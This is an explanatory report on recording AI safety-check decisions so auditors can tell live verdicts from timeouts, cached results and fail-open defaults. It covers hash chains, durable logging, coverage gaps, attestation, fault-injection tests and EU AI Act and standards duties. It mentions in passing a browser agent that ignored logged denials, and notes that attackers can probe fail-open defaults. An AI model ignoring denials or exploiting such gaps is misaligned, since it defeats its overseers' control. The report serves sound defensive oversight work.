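New formats benefit from worked examples. The Authentication-Results header has a marker for cases where a local rule overrides a check's result. Kucherawy reports that the original specification did not fully describe the marker or give an example of it, so nobody had used it as intended.

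Here is a complete record for the invoice, which the classifier examined:

```
decision         51907
time             2026-11-30 09:14:02.118
action           send_email
item             message 8830127, keyed hash 7c1e90b4
policy version   31
combining rule   any block stops the email (version 11)
outcome          allow
recorded by      safety service
gateway entry    sent 09:14:02.264, no default applied
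                 (recorded by mail gateway)

name              returned      used   source           reason     version
card-number rule  no_match      -      rule             -          5, for policy 31
supplier rule     no_match      -      rule             -          3, for policy 30
classifier        allow         allow  live             -          4.2
judge model       not_run       -      -                low_score  2.0
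```

The customer file, which left after a timeout, has this record:

```
decision         51911
time             2026-11-30 09:14:20.305
action           send_email
item             message 8830164, keyed hash e2a85f13
policy version   31
combining rule   any block stops the email (version 11)
outcome          allow
recorded by      safety service
gateway entry    sent 09:14:20.611, no default applied
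                 (recorded by mail gateway)

name              returned      used   source           reason     version
card-number rule  no_match      -      rule             -          5, for policy 31
supplier rule     no_match      -      rule             -          3, for policy 30
classifier        inconclusive  allow  failure_default  timeout    4.2
judge model       not_run       -      -                no_score   2.0
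```

A decision record has a row for every check that was due, even if the check did not run, so a missing row points to a fault in the logging. This inference doesn't work for the Cache-Status header, because adding an entry is optional for each cache.

Suppose the company stores the upper part of each record in a table called `decisions` and the rows for the checks in another called `checks`. This query then finds the emails that the system allowed with the help of a failure default:

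```
SELECT d.id, d.time, c.name, c.reason
FROM decisions d
JOIN checks c ON c.decision_id = d.id
WHERE d.outcome = 'allow'
  AND c.used = 'allow'
  AND c.source = 'failure_default'
```

The query returns only the customer-file email. Changing `'failure_default'` to `'live'` makes it return only the invoice email. An auditor could also count the classifier's rows by source and result to get the live block rate and the share of inconclusive results.

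### Private data and help for attackers

Both records leave out the email's text and instead store a keyed hash in the `item` field, which the company computes from the text and a secret key. An investigator who finds a copy of the email in the sender's mailbox can have the company recompute the hash to confirm that the safety service received the same text. A hash without a key would protect short or predictable messages poorly, because anyone with the log could hash likely texts until one matched.

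Leaving out the text does not remove every privacy problem. OASIS points out that disclosing just the types of requests a person makes may violate a privacy policy. For example, a log showing that an employee writes to the company doctor every week would be sensitive even without the text. The sample records therefore omit the sender and recipient. Investigators with permission to read the mail server's log can find both there by message number. This reduces the exposure but doesn't fully solve the problem, and Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing among the open problems for AI agents.

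The reasons in a record can also help attackers. A message to the user such as "allowed after a timeout" would reveal that anything slow enough gets through. Nottingham describes a similar risk for web caches, where knowing how a cache builds its key can help an attacker plant a false entry. Nottingham's suggested remedies include leaving the header out or sending the key only to authorised clients. Disguising the key does not remove the risk. XACML allows a decision point to withhold the details of an internal error from the enforcement point.

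For the assistant, it makes sense to tell the employee only whether the email was sent and to keep the full record in a log with restricted access. The decision point has to store any details it withholds from others, or the auditor won't have them either. Secrecy gives limited protection, because a patient attacker can discover the fail-open default by sending large attachments and watching which ones arrive, and could exploit it whether or not anyone recorded it.

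### The minimum and the extras

A company that finds the full record too large can start with a smaller one:

| Auditor's question | Minimum | Useful extras |
|---|---|---|
| Which checks were due, and which ran? | One row per due check, including those not run | Time each check took |
| What did each check return? | `returned` | Score, threshold, share of the text examined |
| Where did the verdict come from? | `used` and `source` | Text of any override |
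| Which versions applied? | Rule, model and policy versions | Model version for which the threshold was set |
| How old was a reused verdict? | Number and time of the original decision | Similarity, facts included in the cache key |
| Why did the system use a fallback? | `reason`, as a short code | Full error message |
| How did the system combine the verdicts? | Combining rule and its version | What a failed check could have returned |
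| What did the system do? | Outcome and gateway entry | Confirmation that the email arrived |

The minimum record contains enough to tell apart the five sources that call for different repairs. The score and the threshold are the best additions after that, because they let the company recheck old decisions when it corrects a threshold. Full error messages can also be valuable, but they sometimes contain pieces of the text under review, so they need the same protection as the emails.

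Systems in which AI agents act for people may also need a field for delegated authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that every important action should be traceable to a person and to what that person actually delegated. For the payroll figures, the field would record which manager gave the standing approval and what it covered. The field matters more when one agent passes work to another, because the agent that finally acts may never have received an instruction from a person.

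Storage is a reasonable objection, but how much it matters depends on the number of decisions. Each sample record is about one kilobyte of plain text. At 10,000 emails a day, the office assistant would produce about 10 megabytes a day, or less than 4 gigabytes a year. A chatbot with 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 gigabytes a day, which is enough to justify some effort to save space.

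Much of that text is repetitive because thousands of consecutive decisions use the same rule, model and policy versions. The company can store each combination once and put only its number in each record. It can keep the extras only for blocks, failures, overrides and a random sample of the rest. It should keep the minimum for every decision, including ordinary allows, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many checks succeeded.

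Filling in these fields should take far less time than the classifier's 300-millisecond limit. Any noticeable delay is more likely to come from waiting for the storage system to confirm that it has saved the record, and the company has to decide whether an email may be sent before that confirmation.

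## Can the record be trusted to be complete and true?

Suppose the safety service allows an email before the storage system has saved the decision record, and the server crashes a moment later. The email has left, but the log contains no trace of the decision, and nothing in the remaining records reveals the loss. An auditor needs a log to meet four separate conditions, and any of them could fail for the customer file:

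| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Unaltered: records stay as the software wrote them | An engineer later changes the source from `failure_default` to `live` |
| Complete: every decision returned has a record | A crash erases the record after the email has left |
| Full coverage: every action passes through a check | The assistant uploads the file to a website, so the mail gateway never handles it |
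| Truthful: the fields describe what happened | The safety service writes `live` although the classifier timed out |

### What a hash chain can detect

Engineers commonly protect a log against alteration with a hash chain. Each record gets a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that a cache uses, and this hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ joins two texts into one. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

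If somebody edits record 51911, the one for the customer file, its text no longer matches its hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to record 51912, and repairing each link breaks the next one, up to the end of the log. A person with full access could recompute every later hash, but the log would then end in a different hash. An auditor who had kept a copy of the old final hash could prove that somebody had changed the log.

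Records missing from the end of a log are harder to detect. If a crash erases the last three records, 51911 to 51913, the log ends at 51910 and every remaining hash is correct. Verification software would give the same result if 51910 had been the last decision. Only evidence from outside the log, such as a saved copy of a later hash, can show that more records existed.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that publishes hashes of its records on a public blockchain. Publishing one hash for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, and the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the researchers' tests. But the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it. Published hashes also do not help with records that a crash erases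 before the next hash is published.

### Saving the record before answering

A more direct protection is to save each record before returning the decision. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested how well this works when parts of one such system, Oathpost, fail. An AI agent's software queries Oathpost before each tool call, and Oathpost allows the call, denies it or requires a person's approval. It evaluates the policy, adds a record to the customer's hash chain in a database, waits for the database to confirm that the record is on disk, and only then builds its answer. If it cannot save the record, it returns an error instead of a decision.

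The agent's software then applies a failure default. Under the strict setting, it refuses the call. Under the lenient setting, which the product ships with, it saves a gap marker, a record that the call ran without a decision, and then runs the call. The software saves the marker on its own machine, so writing it does not depend on the service that failed.

Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

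1. Every decision that a client received has exactly one record, with the same outcome.
2. No request has more than one decision record.
3. Every decision record belongs to a request that somebody sent.
4. The hash chain verifies.
5. An agent under the strict setting runs a call only after a recorded "allow". An agent whose policy is only monitored, under the lenient setting, leaves a decision record or a gap marker for every call it runs.

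The log alone cannot show whether the first property holds. Shaw therefore gave each request a unique number, had the client keep its own list of the answers it received, and compared that list with the chain after every run.

Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including stopping, killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network connection to it, filling its storage, and killing the decision point. Shaw did five runs with each fault and five with none, for a total of 70 runs of 75 seconds each. The clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals. The other 1,668 requests got no answer. The comparison showed no violation of the first four properties, and every chain passed verification.

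To check that the comparison could detect missing records, Shaw changed the database setting so that it confirmed each record before writing it to disk, then killed the database in five more runs. Seven decisions that clients had received were missing from the chain afterwards, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, because the lost records were the newest. Saving a record before answering the client therefore protects it only if the database writes it to disk before confirming the save.

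The number of requests makes the result of zero violations look stronger than it is. Records are at risk mainly in the fraction of a second around a fault, so Shaw counts fault events instead of requests, and most kinds of fault have only five events. Even if a kind of fault lost a record 45% of the time, five runs without a loss would happen about one time in 20.

The faults did produce the opposite error, in which the chain held a decision that the client didn't receive in time. In 287 cases the client never got an answer, and in another 4,548 the decision arrived more than two seconds after the client had sent the request. Oathpost's client software stops waiting after two seconds, so by then it would have refused the call or run it under the failure default. An "allow" in the chain therefore proves that Oathpost decided to allow the call, but not that the call ran. In the assistant's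 records, the gateway entry shows whether it ran.

### When the log holds two sources for one call

Shaw's tests also show how a system can accurately record the sources of its decisions during a failure. Oathpost stores counters in Redis, an in-memory database, for rules such as a limit on how many calls an agent may make. When Redis is down, Oathpost refuses requests from agents under the strict setting. For monitored agents, it decides without the counters and marks each rule that needed them "not evaluated" instead of passed. In the ten runs in which Shaw killed or froze Redis, 2,118 records contained this mark. An auditor can use it to find these decisions and see which rules had no part in them.

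When a rule fails, Oathpost gives it the status `NOT_APPLICABLE` and writes "not evaluated" only in an additional text. An auditor who counted the statuses without reading that text could mistake rules that failed for rules that did not apply. XACML would label a failed rule "Indeterminate" instead.

To test the fifth property, Shaw did a separate set of runs that put 17,810 tool calls through Oathpost's real client software, and killed the database, the decision point or Redis in most of the runs. No agent under the strict setting ran a call without a recorded "allow", and every call by a monitored agent left a decision record or a gap marker. But 65 calls left both, because Oathpost needed more than two seconds to decide when Redis was down. The client software timed out, ran the call and wrote a gap marker, and Oathpost then finished its evaluation and recorded a decision.

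Both records are accurate, but only the gap marker shows that the failure default made the effective decision. The same could happen in the office assistant if the mail gateway stopped waiting and sent an email just before the safety service recorded a live "allow". An auditor who read only the safety service's records would conclude that the classifier had cleared the email before it left. Adding up decision records and gap markers would count the email twice. Shaw suggests that each gap marker refer to the decision the client abandoned, and that the client send its deadline with the request so that Oathpost can refuse once the deadline has passed. The tested version did neither.

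These results come from one laptop, which Shaw also used for other work, and Shaw wrote both the system and the program that checked it. The tests simulated only accidental faults, one at a time. A dishonest administrator could delete the newest records before a signed summary covers them, and in Shaw's exports several hundred records at a time were not yet covered. Shaw did not test a power failure. The weakened setting showed only that the comparison can find missing records, not whether it can find duplicates or records without a request. The tests are good evidence that the design works under ordinary faults, but repeating them independently on separate machines would make that evidence much stronger.

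### What it costs to wait for the disk

At low load, adding the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or about 45%. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second while 99% of the answers arrived within half a second. This rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions.

The limit exists because each hash depends on the one before it, so Oathpost must add records to a customer's chain one at a time. Each addition occupies the chain for about 13 milliseconds, which allows about 77 a second. Only about 2.5 of those milliseconds are spent waiting for the disk, and most of the rest are spent exchanging messages with the database and preparing the record. The setting that had lost seven decisions raised the median rate only from 58.5 to 59.6 per second, so a company that chose it for speed would risk missing records for a gain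 of about 2%.

Each customer has a separate chain, and four customers' chains together recorded about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. The office assistant, with 10,000 emails a day, needs to record less than one decision per second on average. A chatbot with 100 million requests a day averages about 1,160 per second and would need about 20 chains at the laptop's rate.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports a far larger slowdown in a prototype that writes records to files instead of a database. When the prototype answered without waiting for the disk, it handled 27,193 requests per second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited after every record, it handled about 242 per second with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding more worker threads did not help, since they had to queue to write their records. The slowdown is probably larger here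 because the prototype has so little other work to do that the disk accounts for nearly all the delay.

Beshane's prototype also returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt contains the record's number and a `durable` field, which shows whether the prototype waited for the record to be written to disk. If the mail gateway kept these receipts, they could prove that record 51911 once existed even if the log now ended at 51910. The company could also send routine emails when the receipt said `durable=false`, and hold emails with customer data until their records were on disk.

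### Logs that may drop records

Many developers choose the opposite order, for much the same reason that others let a failed check pass. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder of the same name for AI agents, and specifies that recording "must never stall or fail the agent it observes". If the local storage is full or the collecting server does not respond, the recorder drops or summarises events. A later technical report, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), describes how the recorder counts the dropped records in a file and seals that file with the rest. A reader can then tell that records are missing, but not what they contained.

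Open Policy Agent, the policy engine that Oathpost uses, keeps its own decision log in memory and uploads it at intervals. It drops the oldest events when the memory set aside for them is full, as Shaw notes in a survey of related systems.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which more than 12,000 PayPal developers use language models. The gateway stops a request if it cannot check access or apply a required data-protection check, but a logging failure never stops traffic. Its first version queued usage records in memory and silently lost records when the queue was full, when repeated delivery attempts failed, when a server shut down, and when a user disconnected before the end of a reply.

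The team then moved the records to the access log of Envoy, the software that carries the traffic. Envoy writes an entry for every request, including those that the gateway rejects and those that arrive while the control service is down. An Envoy crash can now lose at most a few seconds of entries. The records mainly track use and cost, but a queue of safety verdicts would lose entries in the same four situations.

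Dropped records can also bias the statistics. A log is most likely to drop records when the system is overloaded, which is also when the classifier is most likely to time out. The missing records would then include an unusually large share of failure defaults, so an auditor using the remaining records would calculate too low a failure rate. A count of dropped records would at least let the auditor work out how large the error could be.

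PayPal's choice is sensible for usage records, because a missing line about cost does less harm than an outage for thousands of people. It is harder to defend for actions that nobody can undo. A system can use different rules for different actions. Shaw describes another recorder, Tracekit, in which an operator sets the rule for each class of tool. While its signing service is down, Tracekit blocks calls to tools in a strict class, lets the others run, and signs a gap record for them later. The office assistant could wait for the disk before sending customer data and use gap markers for meeting invitations.

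### Actions that never reach a check

A log of every safety decision can still miss much of what an agent did. If the office assistant can run commands, it might upload the customer file straight to a website. The upload bypasses the mail gateway, so the safety service gets no request and records nothing.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measured this gap by comparing the decision records of several safety controls with observations from the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files and the network. In the test, an agent's software performed 15 fixed actions. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight included writing a file, starting a program, opening a network connection and reading credentials.

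One setup combined the agent software's own permission checks with a gateway in front of its tools. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control inside the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together, the two kinds of control would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The kernel's records contain a file name or a network address but not the tool or the conversation behind the action, so investigators would need both logs.

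The result depends on which actions were tested. Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 paths by which an agent can act, but the test used only four. An action counted as "checked" if it passed through a control, whether or not the control judged it correctly.

The kernel's observations can also confirm a denial. Toyoda and colleagues accept a recorded denial only if those observations show no sign that the action took place. An auditor using this test would have found that the browser agent ignored the denials in Skyvern's log.

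### A valid signature on a wrong label

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a text and that nobody has changed the text since. If the safety service writes `live` for a classifier that timed out and then signs the record, the signature is valid even though the label is wrong. Beshane states that a signature does not prove that a model or a policy ran correctly. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that anyone with the signing key can produce a false record that no later check will detect.

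A stronger method can prove which program ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for people who use somebody else's agent online and have only the developer's word that it has a guardrail. The guardrail runs in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. When the guardrail program loads, this environment computes a hash of its code. For each reply, it signs a statement containing this hash and a second hash that covers the user's message and the reply. The guardrail's code is public, so users can compute the expected hashes and compare them with the signed ones.

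The researchers tried 210 times to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed statement, or the reply, and verification detected every attempt. Replies and guardrail checks took between 25% and 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and the server used in the test cost about 18 times as much per hour.

Even this proof does not establish the decision source. In the experiments, the guardrail program sent each text to the classifier Llama Guard 3, which ran on an outside company's servers. The signed statement covers the program that made the call but not the classifier. If such a program returned "safe" whenever the classifier timed out, it would still have run as published, and the proof would be valid. A user could learn from the code that this default exists, but not whether it produced a given reply. The program could fix this by including the decision source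 in the output that the environment signs.

The guardrail may also be wrong. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the same experiments, and a dishonest developer can study the public code to find ways around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

### Breaking a check on purpose

The timeout test for buyers of guardrail products is a simple case of fault injection, in which engineers cause a failure whose correct label is known and then read the record. It is also the most practical way for a company to check its own labels. For the office assistant, a set of tests might look like this:

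| What the tester does | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Sends a harmless new email with everything working | `allow` from the classifier, source `live` |
| Delays the classifier's reply to 400 milliseconds | `inconclusive`, source `failure_default`, reason `timeout` |
| Replaces the classifier's reply with garbled text | `inconclusive`, source `failure_default`, and a reason other than `timeout` |
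| Sends the same harmless email again | `not_run`, a cached verdict, and the number of the original decision |
| Stops the whole safety service | A gateway entry or gap marker showing that the gateway applied its own default |
| Fills the log's storage | No email sent, or a gap marker stored elsewhere |

The test without a fault is necessary because software that wrote `failure_default` in every record would pass the test with the delayed reply. Testers should also read the record in the auditor's copy of the log, since a correct label can disappear before it reaches that copy. Sasidharan and colleagues found that Envoy silently discards the details that their control service attaches to a request unless Envoy's configuration lists them. Every column that depended on those details was empty, and only a test of the complete system with a real copy of Envoy revealed the problem.

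Toyoda and colleagues start every measurement with a similar test. They send an action that the policy must deny, and continue only once the control has refused it and the log shows the denial. Without this test, a control that was still starting up would look like one that does not cover the action.

Fault injection can test only for failures that somebody has thought of. Labels can also be correct when the model itself is broken, like KinyaMed's, so the tester needs a few emails that the classifier should block and a few that it should allow. An update or configuration change can break a label that was correct before, so the company should repeat the tests after each one. It should also mark the test emails in the log, or auditors will count the staged timeouts as real ones.

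## What do laws and standards require, and what should they add?

Suppose the company doesn't change the office assistant's log, so the log still records an email sent after a classifier timeout as an ordinary "allow". Few current laws and draft standards on AI logging would clearly forbid this, because most require a company to record events but not to show how the system reached a verdict.

### The EU AI Act

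The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. The office assistant is probably not high-risk, but it would become so if the company used it to filter job applications. After a timeout, the assistant could then send a rejection letter that a check should have held for a person to review.

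*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must cover events relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for monitoring the system after its sale, and for helping the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation.

Five lines of "allow" are an automatic recording of events, so they meet the first requirement. Whether they meet the second is debatable. A regulator could reasonably hold that a failed check is relevant to risk and that a log that hides the failure doesn't help anyone identify it. The company could reply that Article 12 mentions neither checks nor failures. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for developers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

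Article 12 sets minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must give the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These requirements could still leave a timeout unrecorded. If a comparison timed out and the software returned "no match", the log would not have to include the face, because the duty to record input covers only matches.

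Two further articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, applies to the deployer. Six months is three times as long as the longest unnoticed failure in Wu's study of a personal assistant, but keeping the logs does not help if the system never recorded which component made the decision.

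These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of any of the three logging articles.

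It also clarified an exemption for older systems. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and a provider that sold one unit before that date may keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 with unlabelled timeouts could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years.

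Another part of the amendment may give some providers a reason to label failures sooner. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can also cover a system not intended for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amendment's examples include "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.

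This rule doesn't require a log of guardrail verdicts. But if a provider's image filter lets images through when it fails, and the log records each failure as a clean image, the provider would have trouble showing how much the filter prevents.

Under Article 25(4) of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that sells it a guardrail must also agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The amendment makes breaches of this duty finable. A provider could use the agreement to demand that the seller make the guardrail export its failures and cache hits. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from the duty, so a provider that builds on one may have to add the labels itself.

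### The logging standards

Technical standards may settle what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, is preparing a European one, prEN 18229-1, for the AI Act. Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers.

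Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in June 2026, when Leon Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. The German standards body DIN now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on the project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but the European version is still a final draft. CEN forecasts that prEN 18229-1 will be published in May 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 in June 2027, which would give developers about half a year before the first logging duties apply.

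The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, published in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists a "source identifier" among the things a log entry can include. This identifier shows which component, system, user or observer "generated the entry", which may not be the component that made the decision. The safety service wrote all five lines in the morning log, so all five would correctly have the same identifier, including the line for the customer file.

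Under another, more useful clause, logging functions "shall be designed and configured to generate logs accurately representing" the relevant events. Recording a timeout as an ordinary "allow" does not represent it accurately. However, the developer chooses which events are relevant based on risk, and must justify the criteria in the technical documentation. A developer who had not thought of check failures as a risk might leave them out and still believe that the log complied.

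VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology organisation, suggests that the draft addresses failures more directly elsewhere. VDE says logs must record the failed operation, any retries and any "fallback mechanisms", along with identifiers for the components involved. A log that recorded a timeout only as "allow" would not meet that description. But the draft has separate clauses for required and recommended information, and VDE does not say which covers fallbacks. If fallbacks are only recommended, a company could omit them.

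Even a strict duty to log errors would miss decisions based on cached verdicts, stale rules and standing approvals, because no check fails when the system uses them. A company could log every error and still present these decisions as fresh judgments.

The European draft has a better starting point. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which contains the May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1, defines an event to include "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". A verdict that never arrived fits this definition. CEN also defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An investigator could not reconstruct how the system handled the customer file from the word "allow" alone.

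A definition alone does not require anyone to log every event that fits it. The draft also requires providers to base the level of traceability on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, for example, they must keep logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute it, which may take more than six months.

### Two older precedents

Other EU laws already require companies to disclose whether a decision was automated. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (2022), a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give reasons and say whether it used automation to make the decision. Large platforms also send these statements to a public database, where they mark each decision as fully, partially or not automated.

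This shows that a source field can work on a very large scale, but the field is too coarse to identify which component made the decision. "Fully automated" is correct whether a classifier judged the post or crashed and a fail-closed default removed a harmless post. The duty also covers only restrictions, so if the classifier times out and the platform leaves a harmful post online, the platform doesn't have to write a statement.

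Securities trading has a more precise rule. EU regulation 2017/590 requires investment firms to state in their transaction reports which person or algorithm was responsible for an investment decision, and which was responsible for executing it. Each algorithm needs its own code, which the firm must use consistently and may not later give to another algorithm. An investigator can therefore trace a trade to the algorithm responsible, even if the firm has since replaced it.

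If a person and an algorithm both took part in a trade, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. This is reasonable for a report with room for one name, but it has the same weakness as a "decided by" field. The report identifies who made the trade but omits the risk checks that let it through, so it would be the same even if one of those checks had timed out.

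### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals for auditing AI agents. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asks it to form a working group on common audit records for agents that act across several organisations. The request was listed as "Proposed" when last updated on 28 May. It mainly covers who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed. Such records would help with the case of the payroll figures, which were sent out on a manager's approval, but not with the case of the classifier that returned no result.

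Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and each version is valid for at most six months. The two drafts below come from individuals, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format whose mandatory outcome field has five values: `success`, `failure`, `timeout`, `denied` and `escalated`. The value `timeout` means that the agent's action took too long. For the customer file, the agent's action, sending an email, succeeded, so the correct outcome would be `success` even though the classifier had timed out. Under a fail-closed default, the outcome would probably be `denied`, the same value as for a real policy violation. The fields for the model and the governing policy are optional.

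The same draft has a much better design in its optional field for sanctions screening, which checks whether a payment involves somebody on a government blacklist. This field records who did the screening, when, and with which version of the list, and its result can be `clear`, `match` or `error`. It could therefore show a failed check, an old result or an outdated list. Sharif could easily extend the same structure to safety checks.

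Developers should not rely on the draft for the law. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but it does not. The draft also gives the original application date of August 2026. This version of the draft expired in September.

The other draft, *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), proposes recording the decision instead of the action, because a refused action leaves nothing to record. Under the draft, the component that decides must sign both refusals and permissions. It must also disclose whether it enforces its own decisions. That disclosure would have warned readers of Skyvern's log that a logged denial did not prove the click had been stopped.

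B also calls for records that show whether the decision came before the action. The safety service could issue a single-use code with each "allow", and the mail gateway would send nothing without one. The code must have a stated validity period, or an old permission could be mistaken for a new one. Some Oathpost calls ran before the system had decided, and with such codes their records would have shown that no decision had yet authorised them.

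If nobody can establish the order, B requires the record to state that it shows only "correspondence", meaning that two records agree about what happened. Without this label, developers must either claim too much or report nothing, and B observes that they claim too much. Much the same argument supports an "inconclusive" verdict. However, none of the required disclosures shows whether a verdict was live, cached or a default. For example, the safety service could issue a valid code and signature for the customer file after the classifier had timed out.

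The table applies the same test to cached verdicts:

| Text | Status | Could a timeout appear as an ordinary allow? | Could a cached verdict appear as a live one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Arguable | Probably |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Final draft by June 2026 | Probably not, if fallbacks are required information | Probably |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, out for comment in May 2026 | Arguable | Arguable |
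| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Law | Yes, because it covers only restrictions | Yes |
| Sharif's draft | Individual draft, this version expired | Yes | Yes |
| B's draft | Individual draft | Yes | Yes |

### Five duties worth adding

The simplest addition is a requirement to label every fallback and every reused verdict. One sentence would be enough: "Logs shall distinguish a verdict that a check reached on the item itself from one that the system reused, took from a rule or standing approval, or substituted because a check failed." Developers could still choose field names and storage. The addition would also end the argument over Article 12, because the morning log clearly does not meet the new requirement.

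The EU could probably do this without amending the Act again. Article 96 provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 12, and the 2026 amendment added the deployer's duties in Article 26. CEN could also put the sentence into prEN 18229-1 before publication. That would have more practical effect, since companies will follow the standard to get the presumption of conformity.

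A second duty would be to publish block rates and failure rates by source. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms' transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, with a voluntary template. The template could include a row for each source.

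Labelling has to come before publication, because publication alone would put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that labels its timeouts might report that its classifier failed on 10% of requests, while a competitor that logs its timeouts as "allow" decisions would report 0%, and customers would then choose the competitor.

The remedy for false zeros is a third duty, to test the labels by breaking checks on purpose. A single staged timeout is not enough if a label is wrong only some of the time. If a share p of timeouts get the wrong label, and each test is independent, the probability that n tests will include at least one wrong label is

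1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a label is wrong in one timeout out of ten, 29 tests give a 95% chance of detecting the error. If it is wrong in one out of a hundred, the same chance requires 299 tests, which a program can run in a few minutes on a copy of the system. For the most serious uses, an outside auditor should choose which faults to test, because a developer is likely to test only the failures that the code already handles.

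Companies should also disclose which kinds of action pass through a check. A list is less misleading than a percentage, because a company usually can't count the actions that bypass its checks. For the office assistant, the company might disclose that the safety service examines outgoing email but not web uploads or shell commands.

The fifth duty is to keep old rules for as long as the logs that refer to them. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only the logs. A log entry that names version 3 of the supplier rule is of little use if the company has overwritten version 3. Rules and policies are short texts, so they are easy to keep. Old models are harder to keep, especially when a supplier hosts them and then withdraws them. In that case, the company should at least keep the scores and thresholds, and its contract should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a version.

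### Would more rules help?

Cost is a serious objection, particularly for small firms. The EU postponed its own rules partly because compliance had proved "heavier than expected". IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a privacy professionals' association, describes small firms that struggle to prove they monitor their systems or keep logs at all. According to the article, teams offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight, when they need to show who reviews decisions, what triggers an intervention, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For these firms, closing such gaps is more urgent than recording the age of a cached verdict.

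Some of the five duties take more work than others. Adding a label to a record that the system already writes takes almost no extra work, while staging failures and publishing rates takes staff time. Small firms tend to buy their guardrails, so it makes sense to put the labelling duty on the seller, who can do the work once for every customer. The law already makes allowances for smaller firms. The Digital Services Act exempts most small companies from transparency reports, and the amended AI Act lets smaller firms submit simplified technical documentation.

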